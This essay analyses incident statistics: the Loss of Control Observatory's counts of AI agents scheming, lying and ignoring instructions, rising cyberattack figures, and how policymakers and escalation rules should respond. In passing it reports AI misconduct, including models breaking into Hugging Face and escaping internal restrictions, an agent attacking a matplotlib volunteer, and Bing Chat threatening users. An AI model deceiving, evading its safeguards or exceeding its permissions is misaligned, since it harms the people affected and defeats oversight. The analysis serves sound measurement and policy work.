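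Shaffer Shane and colleagues also fitted a regression to the daily counts and found that incidents grew by about 47% a month. The growth left after allowing for the number of reports and negative posts works out to about 27% a month, or a factor of 2.6 over the four months between the two periods. So general attention seems to account for a good part of the rise, but not most of it. The statistical evidence for the remaining growth is weaker than it looks from the paper's most striking figures. Its p-value, the probability of seeing a trend at least this strong if there were none, rises from less than one in a billion to 0.006 once the model allows for overdispersion.

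At least three other explanations remain. The first is that people may have used agents more. Several popular coding agents came out during those months, including the open-source OpenClaw, and neither comparison series measures how much people used them. If the number of agent runs also grew by a factor of 2.6, that would explain all of the remaining growth, even if no agent became less obedient.

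People may also have started posting better evidence. Because three quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5, a small improvement in posts just below the threshold could raise the total sharply. Suppose that each month 60 posts score 5 and 300 score 4, many of them because the screenshot cuts off half the conversation. If a fifth of those 300 users start posting the whole exchange and their posts score 5, the count doubles to 120. Growth in incidents that scored 6 or more would be less affected, and the Observatory could publish it separately.

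Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that software developers posted most of the cases recorded in 2026. The count could therefore also rise because more developers joined the conversation or learned from a viral case what was worth posting. Negative posts about AI would not show whether this had happened, because they come from all kinds of users. Developers' complaints about ordinary bugs in the same agents would be a better comparison, because they should rise with both usage and the size of the audience. If reports of disobedience rose faster than reports of crashes and broken code, usage could not explain the difference.

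Shaffer Shane and colleagues are careful about most of this. They write that models may have become more inclined to scheme, but that wider deployment of agents, heavier use of them or changes in reporting could also explain the rise. They add that their method cannot reliably track changes in this inclination, because they don't know how many interactions went well. The paper is fairly good evidence that more of these incidents happened in early 2026 than in late 2025, but weak evidence that the average agent misbehaved more often.

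### The doubling in July 2026

In August the Observatory announced another jump. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, gives 158 incidents for June and 306 for July, a ratio of 1.94. If incidents are independent, the 95% interval for that ratio is about 1.6 to 2.35. The Observatory's earlier daily counts had a variance about 1.8 times the Poisson value, which would widen the interval to 1.5 to 2.5. A variance four times the Poisson value would widen it to 1.3 to 2.8. All three intervals are above 1, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

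June was an unusually quiet month, though. July averaged 9.9 incidents a day, almost the same as the 10.0 a day in February and March. According to Sina, the Observatory recorded a new peak of 338 incidents in the 30 days to August 7, or 11.3 a day, compared with 10.5 a day at the previous peak in March. If the March figure also covers 30 days, the difference is 23 incidents, which could easily be chance. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) correctly reported the record, but an analyst should ask why June was so low as well as why July was high.

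Publicity is an obvious possible explanation for the July rise. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which could have led people to post stories about their own agents. The disclosure itself shouldn't have been counted, because the Observatory tries to exclude incidents from tests. InternetUA's report on the July figures, *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026), says the Observatory cautions that its numbers depend on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to talk about problems.

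Daily counts would test whether the rise came from publicity or a new product. If publicity caused it, the count should stay near June's level until about July 21, jump within a day or two, and fade as the news did. Reports that scored too low to count should jump as well. Many of the new posts might describe incidents from weeks earlier, so the jump would be smaller in a chart arranged by incident date. If a new model or agent caused the rise, it should start when people began using that product, and most of the additional reports should involve that product.

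The published totals already narrow the possibilities. The 30 days to August 7 began on July 9, and they contain 32 more incidents than July does. The first seven days of August must therefore have had 32 more incidents than the first eight days of July. Here are two patterns that fit all the totals, in incidents per day:

| | Jump on July 21 | Higher rate from July 1 |
|---|---|---|
| June | 5.3 | 5.3 |
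| July 1–20 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| July 21–31 | 18.2 | 9.9 |
| August 1–7 | 10.6 | 15.9 |

The first pattern is a brief spike, as one would expect from publicity. In the second, incidents had nearly doubled three weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, so something else must have started the rise. A gradual climb through July would fall between the two. Someone with the daily counts could tell these patterns apart in minutes. At June's rate, the last 11 days of July would have had about 58 incidents, and even with a fourfold variance, 200 would be far outside the normal range.

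The news came out on several dates, which makes a test based on July 21 less clean. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI had published another post earlier that week about the same model escaping its internal restrictions. Fowler's *Fragments* (2026) recounts that Anthropic then looked for similar cases and announced three on July 30. CERT-EU, the European Union's cybersecurity service, also covered those three in a briefing. An analyst should allow for each of these dates and for any major agent release in the same weeks.

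The Observatory also reports that a growing share of incidents show more severe deception or misalignment, which is evidence against the idea that people merely started posting trivial cases. But its 0-to-9 score is higher for strong evidence as well as for serious behavior. If the severity claim relies on that score, better screenshots would raise both the number of incidents and their apparent severity. Company logs would be a far more independent check because they don't depend on who posts on X.

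### Did cyberattacks increase in 2026?

Several organizations count cyber incidents in different ways, so checking a rise against independent sources works better here. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, recorded 1,371 cyber incidents from July to September 2026, the most in any quarter so far (Martin, 2026, *Record number of cyber incidents reported to UK privacy regulator*). The figure includes only incidents that organizations discover and report. It is provisional, but final counts are usually close to the provisional ones.

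Claims Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026) reports that clients of the insurance broker Marsh also had more incidents, with 105 in the last two weeks of October compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May. Chance would not normally produce such a large difference, even with a fourfold variance, unless someone chose those fortnights because they differed. Marsh may also have gained clients in between, and the article doesn't give the number of clients, so readers can't calculate the rate of incidents per client.

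News about AI-powered hacking could raise both of these counts by making companies more alert, but it would not make criminals name more victims. Ransomware gangs run *leak sites*, where they name organizations to pressure them into paying. Martin reports that the security company Sophos counted more than 1,200 new names worldwide in October, a record and nearly two thirds more than a year earlier. About 350 British organizations had appeared by mid-November, up roughly 50%. Gangs can exaggerate, and victims who pay quickly may never appear, but these flaws have little in common with those of the ICO's data.

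Some figures fit less well. Ransomware reports to the ICO fell from 1,253 in 2023 to 620 in 2025, and from 111 to 102 between the second and third quarters of 2026. The last drop could easily be chance. *Industrial Ransomware Analysis for Q3 2026* (Mooney, 2026) found an 11% rise in ransomware incidents at industrial organizations in the same quarter. One possible explanation is that gangs increasingly steal data and threaten to publish it without encrypting anything, and that the ICO files such cases under another category. Most of its new cases were in the category "other cyber incidents". Martin could not determine whether the ICO's ransomware category includes extortion without encryption, so this explanation remains a guess.

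The breakdown by sector is informative too:

| Sector | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail and manufacturing | 205 | 296 | +44% |
| Charities and voluntary organizations | 79 | 145 | +84% |
| Online technology and telecommunications | 76 | 120 | +58% |
| Education and childcare | 135 | 115 | −15% |

Schools may have reported less because of the summer holidays. The near doubling in reports from charities is worth checking, because a single breach at a shared software supplier can lead dozens of its customers to file reports. Counting such a breach once would show whether attacks on charities became more common or one attack reached many of them.

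The ICO's data also allow a comparison, because organizations must report accidents that don't involve hackers, such as emails sent to the wrong person. About 3,200 of the record 4,604 reports were not cyber incidents. If those also rose sharply from the previous quarter, organizations were probably reporting more of everything, but that explanation is much less likely if they stayed flat.

Even without that comparison, the evidence that attacks increased is fairly strong. Regulators, insurers' clients and the criminals' own sites all indicate an increase, and some incident response firms told Martin they were turning clients away.

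### Did AI cause the increase?

The evidence about AI's role is much weaker. Claims Journal's article gives two totals from Marsh, neither of which separates attacks that used AI from the rest, though it opens by saying the data "showed" that AI is accelerating attacks. The claim about AI is the expert judgment of a Marsh executive, Meredith Schnur, who said the company "could attribute AI to a significant number of these". Schnur sees many cases and may well be right, but that statement doesn't include a count.

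Rafe Pilling of Sophos told Martin that established gangs were adopting AI and that more attacks involved AI agents. But he attributed the recent surge in leak-site victims mainly to three groups, Qilin, The Gentlemen and n0n. He also described a sudden surge worldwide but a steady climb in Britain all year. A new AI tool that became available everywhere at once would not by itself explain that difference.

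AI's contribution is hard to see partly because AI-assisted attacks may look like ordinary crime. Mishcon de Reya's *Monthly Cyber Threats Report* (2026) describes a joint warning by the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which expects AI to speed up and amplify existing threats rather than create entirely new types of attack. If so, investigators will keep finding unpatched software and stolen passwords, whether or not a model helped the attacker exploit them.

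One possible cause of a real rise is that attackers had more software flaws to exploit. Epoch AI, a research group, recorded a spike in newly published severe vulnerabilities in July 2026, and AI tools can find such flaws. But defenders use the same tools, and the publication of a flaw doesn't show that anyone exploited it. Agencies also keep revising the severity ratings. Epoch AI's figure for the highest monthly count before Anthropic's Mythos model appeared has already risen from about 440 to about 490, so a jump of a tenth in this series might only reflect revisions.

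To show that AI caused the rise, analysts would need to find that attacks increased most where AI helps attackers most. If AI lets attackers exploit known flaws faster, the time between a flaw's publication and the first attacks should shrink, and break-ins through unpatched software should grow faster than those that rely on a bribed employee. Gangs that adopted AI early should also have gained victims before the others did. Incident response firms could test these predictions if they recorded how the attacker got in, when the flaw became public, and what traces of AI tools they found.

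## What should policymakers do before the cause is known?

Investigators may need months to establish how much AI contributed to the rise in cyberattacks, and officials often have to respond sooner. A rule from decision theory can help them. An action is worth taking when

probability that the rise is real × loss the action would avert > cost of the action

Suppose a consumer agency's count of scams that use AI-cloned voices triples in a quarter, from 1,000 to 3,000. The agency could ask banks to hold unusual transfers for a day. This would cost $1 million and avert $20 million in losses if the rise is real, so it is worth doing if the probability of a real rise is above 1/20, or 5%. The agency could also make phone companies install new caller checks, which would cost $10 million and avert a further $20 million if the rise is real. The checks are worth requiring only if that probability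 is above 10/20, or 50%.

If the agency thinks there is a 30% chance that the rise is real, holding transfers has an expected gain of $5 million and the caller checks have an expected loss of $4 million, so it should hold transfers and put off the checks. It doesn't need an exact probability, because any probability between 5% and 50% leads to the same decisions.

The rule counts only the loss that the action would prevent. The scams might cost victims $200 million, but a ban that fraudsters ignore would prevent almost none of that. The rule also applies only to responses to a rise. A harm that has been steady for years may also deserve action.

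### What is more information worth?

With a 30% chance that the rise is real, the agency would not install the caller checks. If it could first find out for certain, it would install them only if the rise was real, and would then gain $10 million. Finding out is therefore worth up to 30% of $10 million, or $3 million.

In practice, evidence is less reliable. Suppose that rescoring a sample of reports confirms the rise 80% of the time if it is real and 20% of the time if it is an artifact. A confirmation would raise the probability that the rise is real from 30% to 63%, which is enough to justify the caller checks. A failure to confirm would lower it to 10%. On average, this test is worth about $1 million. If waiting for the result reduced the savings from the caller checks by a tenth, the test would be worth about half as much.

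Neither result would change the decision about holding transfers, since even 10% is above 5%. The agency therefore has no reason to wait for the test before calling the banks.

Another advantage of the holds is that the agency can end them within a day, whereas phone companies can't recover what they spent on equipment. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) traces the case for reversible measures to the economists Arrow and Fisher, who showed in 1974 that uncertainty lowers the expected benefit of an action that may do irreversible damage. This is because the action removes the option of choosing differently once more is known. Economists call the value of keeping that option open the *quasi-option value*.

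### The first day, week and month

An agency can start with the quickest checks, which may also explain most of the jump:

| When | Task | Would raise the response | Would lower the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | Ask the largest reporter what changed | Nothing changed except the number of cases | A new scanner, a backlog or repeated reports |
| First week | Read the change logs for forms, definitions and detectors | No change near the time of the jump | The jump starts on the day of a change |
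| First week | Sort the reports by event date | Recent events are rising, even with late reports still to come | Most of the added reports describe old events |
| First month | Rescore a sample with the old and new detectors | Both show the rise | Only the new one shows it, and most of its extra flags are false |
| End of the month | Decide on the costly steps | The probability is above the threshold | The probability is below it |

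It makes sense to contact the largest reporter first because one organization often accounts for most of a jump. In 2025, a single call to Amazon might have prevented six months of misleading headlines about the CyberTipline. In the scam example, the agency might learn that 1,200 of the 2,000 added reports came through a new button in one bank's app. Excluding those, reports would still have risen from 1,000 to 1,800. Had the button not existed, the rise might have been larger than that, because some of the people who used it would have phoned instead.

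On the first day, the agency should also ask companies to preserve the conversations or recordings needed for rescoring. Keeping them reduces users' privacy, so the request should cover only a sample and have an end date.

Some findings weaken the case for one response and strengthen the case for another. If the new detector catches real scams that the old one missed, scams may not have increased, but there were always more victims than the agency thought. The agency then has more reason to expand victim support and less reason to look for whatever changed last month.

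Temporary measures should expire unless somebody renews them. Otherwise the agency may leave the transfer holds in place for years because nobody wants to be responsible for ending them.

### The case for acting early

Evidence of harm from AI is usually late and incomplete, partly because existing trackers depend mainly on the media, as the Federation of American Scientists notes. Gomez and colleagues also describe a problem they call *detection asymmetry*. Developers are often the only ones who can see a danger early, and they have the least incentive to report it. The people who could judge the harm can't see the event that led to it. Officials who wait for confirmed cases may therefore be waiting for evidence that nobody can produce.

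*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that the available evidence is also biased. Companies choose what to disclose. For example, Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure. A clean record can be misleading when the danger is a rare disaster. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

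Casper and colleagues also describe how industries have used demands for more evidence to delay regulation of tobacco, acid rain, damage to the ozone layer and climate change. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who later turned against the company's campaign: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

Delay does more damage when a harm is growing fast. If the harm really doubles every two months, it will be eight times as large by the end of a six-month inquiry. Some of the loss occurs while officials wait, which reduces the loss that an action can avert under the decision rule.

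Some harm is also permanent. A company can switch off an image generator, but it can't retrieve the images people have saved. Gomez and colleagues recommend that the first assessment of an incident assume the harm is as irreversible as the first reports allow. Officials can lower the rating later, but if they start too low, they may lose the chance to respond at all.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that evidence should include modeling, simulations and adversarial tests as well as observed harms, and stresses that early opportunities to make policy are important. If a test shows that a model can help build a weapon, policymakers have good reason to act even if no incidents have been recorded.

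### The case against, and where the two sides agree

Acting early can do harm when the diagnosis is wrong. The misread CyberTipline figures helped senators promote a bill that would probably have increased the count that alarmed them. A law aimed at the wrong cause also takes up political attention and may be hard to repeal.

Alarm can overwhelm investigators as well. Suppose a team can read 500 reports a week, five of which describe a child in immediate danger. After a burst of publicity, companies lower their thresholds and send 1,000 reports, with the same five emergencies among them. If the team reads them in random order, it will miss half of the emergencies that week, on average. Wei and Heim warn against setting incident-reporting thresholds so low that reports flood the system.

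Officials can also lose the trust of the people who supply the data. If a regulator punishes whichever company reports the most misuse, companies will learn to look less hard for it. Wei and Heim contrast two US safety reporting systems, both run by NASA. The aviation system removes names from reports and partly protects the people who file them from penalties, and it has received more than two million reports since 1975. The railroad version attracted only 23 of about 800 companies, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective.

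These objections mostly apply to costly, lasting or punitive measures, and are much weaker against calling a company, preserving records or warning banks. Casper and colleagues make a similar distinction between *substantive regulation*, which limits what developers may do, and *process regulation*, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that thin evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules, such as incident reporting, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

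Casper and colleagues criticize an article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen others, but the two groups disagree less than one might expect. In the passage Casper and colleagues quote, strong evidence is required only before "highly committal policy". The decision rule supports both positions, since its threshold for acting rises with the burden a step imposes.

Process rules may also reduce harm directly. Wei and Heim cite Kesari (2023), who found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10%. But process rules also create work. Casper and colleagues call the risk of some companies having to do unnecessary paperwork to register their models "practically negligible". That seems right for a registration form but is less convincing for incident reports, because somebody has to read each one.

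The hardest disagreements are about expensive actions to prevent possible catastrophes. If an action costs $10 million, a 10% chance of the catastrophe is too low to justify preventing a $20 million loss, but any chance above 2% is enough if the loss would be $500 million. The argument is then mainly about the size of the loss, and a rising incident count is little evidence of that. Assuming a large enough loss can also justify almost any action, so people who rely on such numbers should explain how the catastrophe would happen and why the action would prevent it.

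### Can any rise be explained away?

A skeptic can nearly always find something that changed just before a jump, such as a detector, a form, the number of users or the amount of news coverage. A company that wanted to delay regulation could offer these explanations one after another, and each would sound reasonable.

Policymakers should require each explanation to come with a prediction that the agency can check by a set date. If publicity caused the rise in reported voice scams, reports of other scams should have risen too, and voice-scam reports should fall within about six weeks after news coverage fades. If a new detector caused it, the old version should show no rise in the same sample of calls, which the company can check in two weeks. If the cause is more people using voice-cloning tools, scams per user should be flat.

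The explanation also has to account for the size of the jump. A rise in a detector's sensitivity from 60% to 90% can explain a 50% increase in correctly flagged cases, but not a tripling.

If a prediction fails, the agency should give the explanation behind it much less weight. It should do the same if the company has the data needed to test the prediction but doesn't provide it by the deadline, since otherwise the company would do best to withhold it. But the company may have an innocent reason for the delay, so a missed deadline should justify only temporary steps.

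Skeptics should also list their explanations at the start. Otherwise, they can keep adding a new one each time the last one fails. People who believe the rise is real should have to make predictions too, for example that banks' own records of fraud losses will go up in the same months.

The cause may still be uncertain at the deadline. For example, the new detector might explain only half of the rise. The agency can still act on a revised probability that the other half is real and on the losses it would prevent if only that half is real.

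### Do escalation rules depend on counts or severity?

Escalation rules determine when someone must pass an incident on to a higher authority. Gomez and colleagues compared the rules in the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 with those in other fields, including DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance:

| Rule | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of laws that protect fundamental rights |
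| SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; a catastrophe, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage; some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
| DORA | Disruption of a critical service that passes thresholds such as 100,000 clients, 24 hours or two EU countries |

All three are based on severity. The numbers in DORA mostly measure the size of an incident, not how many incidents there were. DORA does require financial companies to combine related incidents over six months, which SB 53 does not.

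A severity trigger is especially useful here because a new scanner or a burst of publicity can't turn a minor incident into a death, but it can miss harm that builds up from many small events. Gomez and colleagues therefore propose a framework for international escalation with both kinds of trigger. It would require immediate escalation, before anyone confirms harm, for expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), or a developer's loss of control over its system. Global health rules set a precedent by requiring countries to notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox.

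The framework groups other incidents that have a common cause and rates their total harm on a five-level scale. The time window is about 30 days if the incidents have the same technical cause, 60 if they involve similar uses and 90 if different models show the same behavior. Gomez and colleagues tried the framework on ten cases. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. The sexualized images made with Grok led to escalation as a group. The coding agent that attacked a matplotlib volunteer led only to an alert, although it had received the Loss of Control Observatory's highest score.

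The time windows could miss related incidents when companies find them late. All four of Anthropic's break-ins came from tests built by the same partner, which suggests a 30-day window. But the first happened in January and the next in April at the earliest, so a window based on event dates would leave out the first. The discovery date may be more useful for linking incidents with a common cause, even though the event date is better for measuring trends.

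Some harms have no single event to report. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For such harms, Gomez and colleagues suggest *tolerance-based monitoring*, which would trigger escalation when a harm rises sharply above its baseline or stays high for a set period. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, say somebody still has to define acceptable baselines and decide how large or fast a change must be to trigger escalation.

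This proposal relies on rates, so measurement artifacts could trigger it. Suppose a company normally flags 0.10% of conversations and must notify a regulator at 0.15%. A new classifier that adds 0.06 percentage points of false positives would raise the rate to 0.16% on the day the company installs it. The company could also stay below the threshold by making its classifier less sensitive. A regulator could prevent both problems by basing the trigger on an unchanged detector or on random samples that people review.

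US proposals are still mostly about collecting reports. In June 2026, members of Congress introduced H.R. 9333, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*. According to House Science Committee Republicans, the bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to set up a voluntary program for reporting AI flaws, with common definitions and a national database. McGregor recommends that governments start with security incidents, where they have more experience and face less political opposition, and add other harms later. That may be the most practical order, but each addition would create a series break, so the database should show a separate total for each category from the beginning.

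The same applies to *near misses*, events that could have caused harm but didn't. Wei and Heim recommend collecting them because they are very informative, and cite an estimate that they can be up to 300 times as common as harmful events. A database that began to accept them could grow a hundredfold with no increase in harmful events.

### What published figures should include

Several groups are working on what an incident report should contain. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, proposes standard fields such as the type of incident, the severity of the harm, technical data and the people affected. According to NIST, the standard ISO/IEC 25870 will cover similar ground. These fields describe individual incidents. A published total also needs information about how somebody produced it:

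| What to publish | Misreading it would prevent |
|---|---|
| Definitions | Taking every "AI-related" report for an AI-generated image |
| Change log | Taking a new survey question for a surge in AI use |
| Denominators, such as users or agent runs | Taking a more popular product for a more dangerous one |
| Event dates | Taking a search of old records for a wave of new incidents |
| Breakdown by reporter | Taking one company's scanner for a national trend |
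| Detector version | Taking a looser filter for more misuse |
| Overlap period | Crediting a whole jump to a new method when part of it is real, or the reverse |

Definitions and a change log take little work to produce. A company already knows when it replaced a classifier or rewrote a policy, and can describe the change in a few sentences. But fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from disclosing these changes, so a regulator may have to specify exactly what to disclose and how courts may use that information.

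Event dates and detailed breakdowns pose the greatest privacy risk. If published figures list one case involving a school in a small town in a certain week, residents may be able to identify the child. Publishing counts by month and combining very small groups would usually prevent this without hiding the trend.

Companies may also refuse to publish usage figures that would help their competitors. They could publish an index instead, with last year's usage set to 100. If incidents doubled while the index went from 100 to 160, readers could calculate that incidents per unit of usage rose by 25% without learning how many customers the company has.

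Details about detectors can help criminals avoid them. Criminals would learn almost nothing from a detector's version number, the date it changed, or the ratio of the old detector's flags to the new one's on the same sample. The company should not publish its thresholds or the patterns it searches for, but it should show them to an independent auditor if someone needs to check its claims.

A breakdown by reporter may make the most diligent company look like the worst offender, so each company's figure should come with a short description of what it searched and how. If naming companies would still discourage voluntary reporting, the publisher could leave out the names and give only the largest reporter's share of the growth.

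Overlap periods require the most work, because a company has to run two systems and review a sample of the results. Reading 500 conversations at two minutes each takes about 17 hours. A large developer can easily spare that time, but a small one might not be able to. Regulators could require overlaps only from the companies that account for most of a total, since changes at the others can barely affect it.
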